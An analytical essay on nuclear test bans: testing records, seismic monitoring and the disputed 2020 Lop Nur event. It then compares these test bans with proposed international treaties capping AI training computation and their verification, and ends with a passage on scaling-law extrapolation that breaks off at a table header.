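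Yearly staffing figures for each speciality would also help separate the effect of the test ban from that of falling orders. If the ban was the main cause, skills needed only for tests, such as drilling for samples after an underground explosion, should have declined fastest, whereas a fall in orders should have hurt factory workers at least as much. The new American warhead programmes will add evidence, since orders have returned while the ban on explosions remains. If young designers become as skilled as their predecessors, the shortage of work probably did more damage than the lack of tests. Their skill will be hard to judge, because nobody can test their designs by exploding them.

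## States with few tests, suspected small tests and threats to resume

A country that stops testing keeps what it learned from past tests, so a ban's effect on it depends on how much it tested beforehand. The table gives the usual public counts of nuclear explosions. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026), by Philipp Rombach of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), gives the same counts for the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

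| State | Nuclear explosions | First | Last acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| India | 6 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 1998 | 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |

The American and British figures both include their joint tests. India and Pakistan each fired several devices almost simultaneously in 1998, so some lists count three tests for India and two for Pakistan. The counts understate China's disadvantage, because Chinese scientists recorded their 45 tests with poorer instruments than the Americans had.

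### Weapons that need no test

A test ban hardly hinders a country that wants only the simplest kind of bomb. The United States had never tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, but the bomb's builders were almost certain it would work. In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck proposed demonstrating that bomb to foreign observers. Mian points out that they expressed no concern in their report that it might fail. South Africa later built six weapons of the same general type without a nuclear test, then dismantled them.

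Mian concludes that all of today's nuclear powers could have built nuclear weapons without any tests, though probably not hydrogen bombs. In 1949 the American government's scientific advisers, who opposed building the hydrogen bomb, warned that it might take many tests to find a workable model.

In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences committee, which Mian quotes, estimated that if the world had given up all its warheads, a dozen or more countries could produce a dozen simple fission weapons within a few months in an emergency. It thought a hundred lightweight thermonuclear warheads might take several years, even for a country that had tried to keep the ability to make them. The estimate assumes a supply of plutonium or enriched uranium, which is usually the harder thing to get.

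Countries with long test records can stay close to designs they have already proved, and newcomers can build a crude bomb without testing. A test ban therefore matters most to countries that have a fission bomb and want a smaller or more powerful one.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India set off five devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and announced that one of them was a two-stage thermonuclear weapon with a yield of about 45 kilotons. Foreign seismologists estimated that the three devices fired together on 11 May had released perhaps 10 to 20 kilotons in all, far less than India claimed. Indian officials answered that the geology of the site and the overlap of the signals had misled the seismologists. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped direct the tests for India's defence research organisation, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen well short of its design yield. The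 scientists who designed the device rejected his account.

Outsiders cannot settle the argument from seismic records alone, because they do not know the intended yield of each device or exactly how the rock carried the signal. Santhanam's account deserves weight because he had access to the test data and was contradicting his own government, though he also wanted India to test again. Indian officials have said the data were good enough to design weapons of up to 200 kilotons. If the secondary failed, that claim depends on an untested correction. India has tried a two-stage weapon once, whereas American designers usually needed several tests for each new model.

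Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May 1998. A semi-official history that Mian cites describes the five devices fired on the first day as boosted uranium weapons with a total yield of about 40 kilotons. It gives a yield of 18 to 20 kilotons for a sixth device, meant for missiles and aircraft. Outside estimates from seismic data were again lower.

Pakistan did not need these explosions to have a usable bomb. Its engineers had run trials without nuclear material for years, and by 1995 the air force had established that an F-16 could drop the untested weapon. Mian thinks Pakistan might never have tested if India had not. The tests confirmed that the design worked and demonstrated this to India.

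Since 1998 Pakistan has deployed cruise missiles too slim for its older warheads and a battlefield missile with a range of 60 kilometres. Mian doubts that these carry the low-yield devices Pakistan tested in 1998, and infers that Pakistan is confident enough to modify its designs without testing them. That is a reasonable inference about what Pakistani officials believe, but deployment is weak evidence that the warheads work, since a government may deploy a weapon that may not work if it expects its rival to be deterred anyway.

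North Korea's six tests show more clearly what full-scale explosions can add. The first, in 2006, probably yielded less than a kiloton, which most outside experts regarded as a partial failure. *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021) lists the third, in February 2013, at magnitude 4.92. The sixth, in September 2017, registered about 6.1. If magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, this difference of about 1.2 implies that the yield grew by a factor of 10^(1.2/0.75), or about 40. The true factor depends on how deep each device was buried.

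North Korea called the last device it tested a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. Most estimates put the yield well above 100 kilotons, which is consistent with a two-stage weapon, but seismic data cannot show how the device was built or whether it would fit on a missile. Even so, the country went from a near-failure to a very large explosion in eleven years and six tests. It never signed the treaty, and its tests brought sanctions, so the ban made this progress more expensive but did not prevent it.

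### How monitors look for a test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, or CTBTO, in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors, even though the treaty is not in force. When complete it will have 337 facilities, and 307 were certified by February 2026, according to a statement by CTBTO (2026). The network uses four methods:

- seismic stations record tremors in the ground
- hydroacoustic stations listen for sound travelling through the oceans
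- infrasound stations pick up very low-pitched sound in the air
- radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases

Seismic stations are the main means of monitoring underground tests, and radionuclide stations can confirm that an explosion was nuclear if any gas leaks out. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in an earlier statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield, and that it recorded all six North Korean tests.

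The 500-ton figure is global, and monitors can detect much smaller explosions in places they watch closely. Many seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors whose signals analysts add together so that random noise partly cancels. Sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of sensors, so an array of 16 can in theory detect a signal a quarter as strong as a single sensor could. Analysts can also compare new recordings with the record of an earlier event at the same place. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, writes that this can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. A 2020 report by two Livermore experts, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, put the detection limit at known test sites as low as a few tons.

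A country can try to hide a test by setting it off in a large cavity, a method called decoupling, which Albert Latter proposed in the 1950s. The greatest reduction on record, in a salt dome, made a test look about 70 times smaller than it was. The Academies' 2012 report put the factor at only 20 to 40 in hard rock, the kind found at China's Lop Nur test site, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). A factor of 20 would make a ten-kiloton explosion look like one of 500 tons. But the tester could not be sure of the factor beforehand, nearby stations might pick up the signal, and gas might escape through cracks. Experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above ten kilotons, according to the National Research Council.

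Detecting a small event is easier than identifying its cause. Floyd has had to rebut social media claims that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret tests, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such questions, but nobody can request one until it enters into force. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on such inspections in 1963.

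### The signal of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling. The full speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He also said that China had prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He gave no yield for the 2020 event, though some accounts attach that figure to it, including Zhou's *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily.

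In 2019 the US State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, but did not accuse it of a violation. The 2026 speech was the first direct accusation. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and an American pretext for resuming tests.

The public evidence consists of faint tremors. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the event had a magnitude of about 2.75. The CTBTO confirmed two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 universal time, but said it could not assess their cause with confidence from that data alone. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which can point to an explosion, but NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look the same when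 most of the evidence comes from one good station, and it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June 2020 over a wide area around Lop Nur, using 76 past events as templates. He found 30 events, 12 of them on the 22nd. Twenty fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to him that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. The alleged test also falls within those hours. None of the events stood out as a test, but the list was computer-generated and no analyst had checked it.

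Rombach takes the accusation more seriously. He describes the two signals as explosions, and argues that an explosion in a cavity followed by the cavity's collapse would produce such a pair. The State Department estimates the yield at 10 tons if the device was in contact with the rock. Multiplying by 20 to 40 to account for decoupling gives 200 to 400 tons, which Rombach considers too much for the chemical explosives in a permitted experiment.

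This argument is largely circular, because the larger yield follows only if the explosion was decoupled, and the main public sign of decoupling is the second tremor. If neither explosion took place in a cavity, about 10 tons of ordinary explosive could account for the signal. That figure is rough, since an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change it by a factor of about 2.5. The CTBTO's positions for the two events are also nearly 60 kilometres apart, whereas a collapse should happen where the explosion did. Locations for such weak events can be badly wrong, so the distance does not rule out a collapse.

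SWP's Rombach acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive, but thinks there would be "strong grounds" for concluding that China had carried out a secret test if Beijing keeps refusing to be open about the matter. Silence is poor evidence, because China is secretive about its whole nuclear programme. China also refused an American invitation to observe work at the Nevada site, as did Russia, but this shows only that it did not want such exchanges. The United States may have secret intelligence that would settle the question, but Yeaw declined to tell reporters whether it did, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

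### What a hidden test could have taught

If the explosion was nuclear and yielded 200 to 400 tons, it was in the range that, in 1995, France and the Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow. The 2012 Academies report said that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country pursue improved implosion designs and confirm that compact weapons work. Tests below 100 tons would be useful mainly for safety checks and for unboosted low-yield weapons. Rombach thinks China was probably collecting data to check its simulations and design small battlefield warheads. Zhao, an analyst interviewed by NPR, also mentioned possible new warheads for hypersonic missiles.

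A single test of that size could not show a primary at full power or a secondary igniting, and decoupling also makes the yield harder for the tester to measure. The tester would learn more from a series, but each test would give monitors another chance to detect the testing.

The United States is trying to improve those chances. NNSA (2026) announced that on 30 September 2026 American scientists set off chemical explosives and released tracer chemicals in a Nevada tunnel, surrounded by seismic, sound, electromagnetic and air-sampling instruments. The experiment was aimed at decoupled explosions. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, Matthew Napoli, a senior official at the agency, later said that the team had prepared a very large cavity 1,000 feet down and fired a very large charge in it. The measurements will help check models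 of how a cavity muffles an explosion. They cannot show what happened at Lop Nur in 2020, and Nevada data can be misleading when applied to the rock of Central Asia, as they were in the quarrel over Soviet yields.

### How restraint weakened

NDTV's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* reports that President Putin signed the law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the treaty on 2 November 2023, saying that it put Russia on the same footing as the United States, which had never ratified. Russia kept its signature, and its officials said it would not test unless the United States did. The withdrawal changed what Russia could legally do less than it might seem, because the treaty was not in force. But it removed one of the few ratifications by a major nuclear power, during the war in Ukraine.

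On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon ruled out nuclear explosions, but DiNanno reopened the question in his speech when he said that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. The United States had already accused Russia of such tests in its compliance reports. DiNanno also spoke of "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint", a day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired.

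The 1992 law that set the American moratorium allows the United States to resume testing if another state tests, and Rombach notes that the charges against China and Russia might provide the legal justification. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then without prompting an American test.

By late October 2026 Washington had still not said clearly whether it would set off nuclear explosions. Kimball told a briefing on 9 October that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). He wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites to show that their experiments comply with the treaty. Some governments dismissed this idea as premature in 2005.

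### Who would gain from new tests

Supporters of testing doubt that simulation will always be enough to confirm that ageing warheads work. They also think deterrence will lose credibility if the United States never tests while its rivals may be testing. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a set of proposals for a new administration, called for an immediate return to testing. During Trump's first term, officials considered using a test to push China into arms talks, but others in the White House dismissed the idea as impractical.

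The main argument against the United States resuming tests is that other countries would learn more from new tests than it would. Ten new explosions each would add about 1 percent to the American record and 22 percent to China's, and would more than double India's, Pakistan's and North Korea's. Rombach writes that experts largely agree that China would benefit most. He also expects Russia to gain more than the United States, because America's lead in simulation and laboratory experiments matters most while nobody can test. Russia's advantage is less obvious, since the Soviet Union carried out 715 tests.

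Test counts somewhat exaggerate how much more China and India would gain from new tests than the United States would. American laboratories have far better computers and instruments than they had in 1992, so they could learn a lot from one well-recorded explosion about whether their simulation codes are right. They might also learn more from each test than China could. But they would be checking warheads they already have good reason to trust, whereas China would be testing designs for which it has little data, and India could find out whether a corrected thermonuclear design works.

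The argument for matching China's alleged tests depends on how much China could learn in secret. If hidden tests are limited to a few hundred tons, they help China with small weapons and provide some checks on its computer codes. If the United States resumed testing openly, China could respond with full-scale tests of new two-stage warheads, which are the tests it lacks most and are too large to conceal in an underground cavity. This argument against resuming would be weaker if China had found a way to hide much larger explosions, but the public evidence does not suggest that it has.

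The United States would also need time to gain much from resuming tests. The Clinton directive on test readiness allows six to ten months for a simple test with few instruments, and up to five years for tests to develop a new weapon. A quick test would therefore serve mainly as a political signal, and other countries could use the two or three years before the first fully instrumented American test to prepare their own.

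## Test bans as a model for AI treaties, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several researchers have drafted treaties that would limit the computation used to train AI models, and some cite the nuclear test bans as precedents. No government has adopted any of these drafts, but their rules are specific enough to compare with the test bans.

### The first drafts

Early proposals drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described ways for governments to check that large training runs follow agreed rules, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These runs need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so generally only sizeable organisations can carry them out. *Taking control* (2023) went further and called for caps on training computation.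 The United States and Britain would set them at home, and the first to do so would draft a treaty for other countries. Under the plan, most major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023, but the year passed without a treaty.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, published a draft treaty written with Akash Wasil. It would forbid anyone, civilian or military, to develop, possess or use an AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Systems trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would stay legal if their developers followed safeguards such as outside audits. It would also ban human-level AI outright, however little computation it takes. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, and Miotti expected them to lower it as better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train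 dangerous systems. His nuclear model was the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The draft of November 2025

The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

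| Computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main training run. Under the draft, people could keep using models made before the agreement, 50 to 100 of which already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could not alter them much. Miotti's text would outlaw those models.

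Other articles would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. Officials would track new chips from the factory and could limit how many the world makes each year. Governments would also restrict research into better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay unrestricted. As a last resort, members could use force against a project that was heading for superintelligence.

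The cap is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and neither was the most powerful model of that year. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The institute would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can find that out until a system exists, and by then it may be too late. It says nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, and describes its cap as a cautious gamble.

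### What the drafts take from the test bans

Scher and colleagues cite three of the test ban treaties. They use the 1974 treaty as a precedent for a numerical cap, and say it was meant to hinder the development of larger warheads and did so at least somewhat. The record supports only part of this, since American designers still developed the W87 and W88, with yields well above the limit. They also write that a precedent shows that governments can put a mechanism in place, and that whether it would work for AI is a separate question.

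Proponents of this model cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty to show that negotiators sometimes leave out what they cannot detect. An AI agreement might likewise start with data centres of more than 100,000 chips and cover smaller ones as monitoring improved. But the treaty's exemption for underground tests lasted 33 years, and American testing increased under it. If an AI agreement left out middle-sized data centres for even a few years, companies would have a strong reason to move their work there.

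Their rule that members may watch one another with satellites and other remote sensing, and must not interfere with each other's observation, comes from the 1996 treaty and several missile treaties.

Their inspection quota allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. They do not make the comparison, but American officials proposed about the same number to the Soviet Union in 1960. Every inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so as written, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Khrushchev's government would have found such a veto easier to accept than the terms it was offered, but it would have made the inspections much less valuable to the Americans.

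### When a cap should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments would decide to loosen a cap. He assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO that limits the computation spent on training a model. He also assumes that even a limit lower than what companies commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. He offers no measurement to support this second assumption, but it fits the view of Scher and colleagues, who added the research restrictions because they expect a cap alone to fail.

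Finke recommends a five-year term. A new organisation would spend that time working out the conditions for raising the limit, and if members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier on four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about as long, so members would have time to react if an outsider began to catch up. The 2025 draft has no end date and requires a year's notice, and a departing country must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Countries that leave a test ban treaty keep their laboratories and warheads, and Scher and colleagues concede that the draft goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties.

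None of the eight arrangements that Finke surveys is a test ban, but the testing pause of 1958 to 1961 is directly relevant to his proposal. He worries that companies expecting a fixed-term agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing to expand. The Soviet Union evidently made similar preparations before it resumed testing in 1961. All three testing powers had also rushed to test before the pause began. An AI cap with a known start date would probably set off a similar rush, and companies could keep using the models they trained during it.

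### Yield is an output, and computation is an input

The 1974 treaty limited the energy an explosion could release to 150 kilotons, so better weapon design could not raise the permitted yield. A FLOP limit applies to an input, the computation developers use. If the treaty had instead limited the plutonium in each device, designers could have used boosting to get bigger explosions from the same amount of plutonium, and the limit would have become less effective with each improvement in design.

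Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what took 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. After about 4.2 years, the gain would reach a factor of 100, and a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval under the draft, could achieve what a run at the proposed limit can today. Sixteen H100s could complete the smaller run in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

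A cap would probably change the rate of improvement, so the calculation holds only if research carries on as before. Negotiators could respond by lowering the limit, as Miotti proposes. To keep pace with threefold yearly gains, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to 10^21 in a little over six years. Scher and colleagues point out that the rules would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers, which they consider neither clearly possible nor desirable. They therefore propose restrictions on research, which would slow the improvement of algorithms directly.

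The choice of unit can cause disputes, as the seismic constant did over Soviet yields. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations, or count every operation regardless of size if that gives a higher total, so that developers can't shrink their total by using shorter numbers. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a run exactly at Miotti's limit would be at twice theirs.

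### The run leaves a model behind

Because a training run produces a model, a cap also limits what companies may sell. Under the 2025 draft, they could keep selling older models, much as governments kept their existing warheads under the test bans. The test bans also let American engineers adapt old weapons such as the B61, but the draft's limit on post-training would restrict how much equivalent work AI developers could do on their old models.

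Developers could still get more from a finished model by writing better instructions for it, connecting it to software tools, or letting it spend more computation on each answer. Using a finished model is called inference, and Daley notes that heavier inference can add new abilities without a new training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise calls a limit on large runs an imprecise way to reduce risk, since danger may come from post-training, inference or better algorithms. Partly for this reason, the 2025 draft provides for regular testing of models. Its list of restricted techniques excludes methods that only change a model's instructions.

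Detecting a violation after the fact is also less useful for training runs than for nuclear tests. If monitors detect a secret nuclear test the day after, the tester has gained some data, but other governments have time to respond before the tester can turn that data into a weapon. If they detect a secret training run the day after it ends, the violator already has the model and may have copied it. Daley writes that detection at that point gives governments information but no warning. But a training run, unlike an explosion, lasts long enough to interrupt. Miotti's draft would require governments to rehearse stopping one before or just after it crosses the limit.

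### Mature warheads, changing algorithms and different customers

Warhead design was mature by 1992, so the American armed services gave up little that they wanted under the ban. AI methods are far from mature. Scher and colleagues point out that current systems need far more data than a person does to learn comparable things, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist that nobody has found yet.

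The 1958 testing pause is the closer parallel, because it came while boosted primaries were still being developed, and work on them nearly stopped. This supports the hope that a cap imposed early can hold a field back. But weapon designers then had almost no way to study boosting without tests, whereas AI researchers under a per-run cap could still use most of their tools.

Demand for AI also differs from demand for warheads. A weapons laboratory works for one government, which can decide that it needs no more warheads and pay its scientists to do something else, as the American government did after 1992. An AI company sells to millions of customers who would still want better products under a cap. It would invest in whatever improvements the law still permitted, and governments would have no easy way to buy it out. Scher and colleagues mention one precedent for paying the researchers themselves,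 the International Science and Technology Center, which since 1994 has helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

Private customers make enforcement easier in one respect. Under a cap, governments police companies, as they already do with chemical firms under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas under a test ban they have to restrain themselves. This advantage disappears once governments start to train their own large models.

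The size of the workforce affects how easily officials can enforce a restriction on research. By insiders' estimates, the United States had only a few dozen good warhead designers in the late 1980s, all working under secrecy rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have taken an introductory course. Officials could plausibly keep track of the few hundred critical staff, but they would struggle to notice if one of the millions found a better training method at home.

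### The substitute for large runs

When nuclear tests stopped, the weapons laboratories moved to simulation on computers that no treaty limited. For AI developers, the obvious substitute for one very large run is many small ones, which need the same chips.

A cap on the size of each run would still let laboratories substitute smaller experiments for large ones. A cap on total computation would limit those too, much as the 1996 treaty would have done for simulations had it rationed the weapons laboratories' supercomputers. The 2025 draft goes partway toward a total cap. It sets no total for each laboratory, but it would allow a ceiling on world chip production, high enough to replace worn-out chips and expand modestly. It would also restrict the design of better chips. Together these rules could stop the growth in experiment compute that companies now expect.

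The draft's definition of a training run might be broader than its drafters intended. It covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including large searches that try out many training settings. A laboratory that ran a thousand small trials to find the best settings might therefore have to count them as one run. The 1990 protocols had a comparable rule for nearly simultaneous explosions, but that rule specified a distance and a time. The AI draft does not specify where one search ends and the next begins, or whether several rounds of post-training on one model are counted together.

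### Finding a hidden run

Nuclear explosions can be detected from thousands of kilometres away because they shake the ground, but training runs produce no such signal. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how governments have checked compliance with nuclear agreements, including test bans. He found that the strongest system used for each kind of treaty had no known major failure. His main lessons for AI come from the inspection of nuclear plants, where operators declare their material and inspectors measure it. He concluded that with enough preparation, above all secure ways to check AI chips without exposing what they compute, the problems would be no worse than ones governments have already solved. An early version of IAEA inspection concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and the same failure would be the greatest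 concern for an AI agreement.

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 chips would need less than 12 days and 100 chips about four months. Remote detection of breaches of the cap is therefore doubtful, much as it would have been for a one-kiloton limit on nuclear tests in the 1980s.

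They would cover the gap with other evidence, such as sales records, interviews and protected informants. That is sensible, since very few factories make the chips and smuggling a thousand of them involves many people. Still, the institute admits that even its rule on clusters of 16 chips probably can't be enforced reliably. A higher cap would be easier to police, because a run of 10^26 FLOP needs far more chips, but it would also permit more capable models.

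### Verification as a political settlement

Daley's proposal is more modest than a cap. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above an agreed size and let monitors observe it, but neither would have to limit its training. He thinks this could suit both governments if each feared being surprised more than it hoped for a lasting lead.

Even so, he expects inspections to cause trouble. The same cluster may serve a commercial product, a research project and a military programme, so an inspector who checks the size of a run may also learn how fast a rival can mobilise its computers. The inspected country then limits what it shares, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and the other side asks for more access. Better analysis also has a drawback, because it reveals more secrets from the same data.

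Politicians then decide how much doubt is acceptable. Daley, following the verification historian Nancy Gallagher, recalls that opponents of a comprehensive test ban argued that cheats could muffle explosions in large cavities. Muffling does work, but the opponents made the most generous assumptions about how easily a cheat could do it. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

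Daley suggests two remedies. The first is monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a run complied and lets the inspected side check what it revealed. He admits that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture. The second is for technical experts to test claims about evasion together, under agreed rules, before governments commit themselves. A joint experiment in 1988 supports this idea, because it did more to settle the dispute over Soviet yields than years of argument. Daley's own example is a group of scientists who spent two decades testing ideas that were later used in the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty. He says an AI agreement could not wait that long.

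### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Daley himself thinks arms control offers methods for AI verification but no proof that rivals will want restraint. Some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality and on each side's ability to destroy the other. If the first country to build a very powerful AI could gain a lasting monopoly, the leader would have little reason to stop. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, and the United States would give up that lead under the 2025 draft.

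Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built with present methods would endanger the country that built it along with everyone else, so no lead is worth having. If leaders believed that, the objection would fail. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Baker, writing in 2023, also expected governments to accept only less burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they considered AI less dangerous, though he thought this might change. The harm from nuclear tests was easier to demonstrate in 1963, since scientists could measure strontium in food, and the American government still refused to give up underground testing.

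Another objection is that an AI ban has to be far more reliable than a test ban. A test ban can tolerate an undetected explosion of a few tons because such a test teaches an experienced country little. Scher and colleagues write that superintelligence must not appear even once, anywhere. They acknowledge that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prevent India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. They propose setting the cap well below any level they think dangerous, so that a small violation would do no great harm. This margin depends on their guess about the danger level being right, and it shrinks whenever algorithms improve.

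Critics also argue that FLOP is a poor measure of danger, because a model trained on good data with good methods can outperform one that used more computation. The institute accepts this and cites critics such as Sara Hooker, but replies that training computation can at least be measured in advance and that outsiders can check it. Yield had the same practical appeal in 1974. It did not measure how accurate a missile was or how well a warhead would survive an attack, and both countries improved their weapons in ways that yield did not reflect.

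### How the rule decides where the work goes

Each rule in these proposals closes some routes to better AI and leaves others open.

| Rule | Work it stops | Where the work could move | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring large runs | Secret large runs | Little reason to move | Notification rules of the 1974 treaty |
| Limit on each run | The largest runs | Smaller runs, post-training, inference | The 150-kiloton limit |
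| Limit on post-training | Large changes to old models | Better instructions, software tools, inference | None, since laboratories could adapt old warheads |
| Limit on total computation | Some experiments of every size | Methods that need fewer experiments, hidden chips | The test quotas that Soviet officials suggested in 1974 |
| Restriction on research | New general training methods | Small unmonitored runs, narrow applications, countries outside the agreement | India's draft ban on laboratory fusion |

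The nuclear record is most informative about limits on each experiment, because governments tried such a limit. The two rules meant to stop displacement, on total computation and on research, have almost no nuclear precedent. Negotiators ignored the Soviet quotas and left laboratory fusion legal. Governments have long kept weapons research secret, and Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 American law that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produces it. But that secrecy was meant to keep knowledge from rivals, and the laboratories continued to improve their own designs.

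The rules also interact. Suppose a laboratory has 10^27 FLOP a year under the 2025 draft, before any limit on chips. It could make a thousand runs at the 10^24 limit if inspectors approved them, but only with techniques already on the list. A researcher who wanted to try an unlisted method in secret would have to keep each run below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody checks, and the same annual budget would cover 100,000 such runs. The research restriction would still make the work illegal, but inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on informants and interviews to catch it. The usefulness of the secret runs would depend on how much a run of 10^22 FLOP can show about a method meant for one a hundred times larger.

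## What small AI experiments can and cannot show about large ones

Even without a legal cap, AI developers often use small runs to predict how a new method will behave in a large one, because a full-size run costs too much to repeat for every idea. Warhead designers did something similar when they fired a primary alone and calculated the rest. The accuracy of the developers' predictions so far gives some idea of what a laboratory could still learn under a cap.

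### Fitting a line to small models

Developers follow a language model's training by its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The excess loss is the part above that floor. Over a wide range it falls as a power of the computation, C:

excess loss = K × C^(−α)

This power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the exponent α is the line's steepness. Researchers can therefore find the line with small runs and extend it to large ones.

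Most of the work is in making the small runs a fair sample. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) built transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, all with the same proportions. At eleven sizes they tried eight learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and worked out a formula for the best rate at any size. They needed the formula because a badly chosen rate at one end of the size range would change the slope of the fitted line. Then they trained the models at length, kept the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, subtracted an estimated minimum of 1.9 and fitted the line. The exponent was 0.093, so each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss above that minimum by about 19 percent.

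### Two methods that tie at 10^20 FLOP

Suppose that the excess loss of algorithm A falls as C^(−0.05), that of algorithm B falls as C^(−0.06), and the two are equal at 10^20 FLOP. To match a run of B that uses C, a run of A needs a larger amount, C_A, given by

(C_A / 10^20)^0.05 = (C / 10^20)^0.06

Solving for C_A gives C_A / C = (C / 10^20)^0.2, so A needs (C / 10^20)^0.2 times as much computation as B to match it. The table sets the excess loss at 10^20 FLOP to 1.

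| Computation (FLOP) | Excess loss, A | Excess loss, B | What B's computation is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
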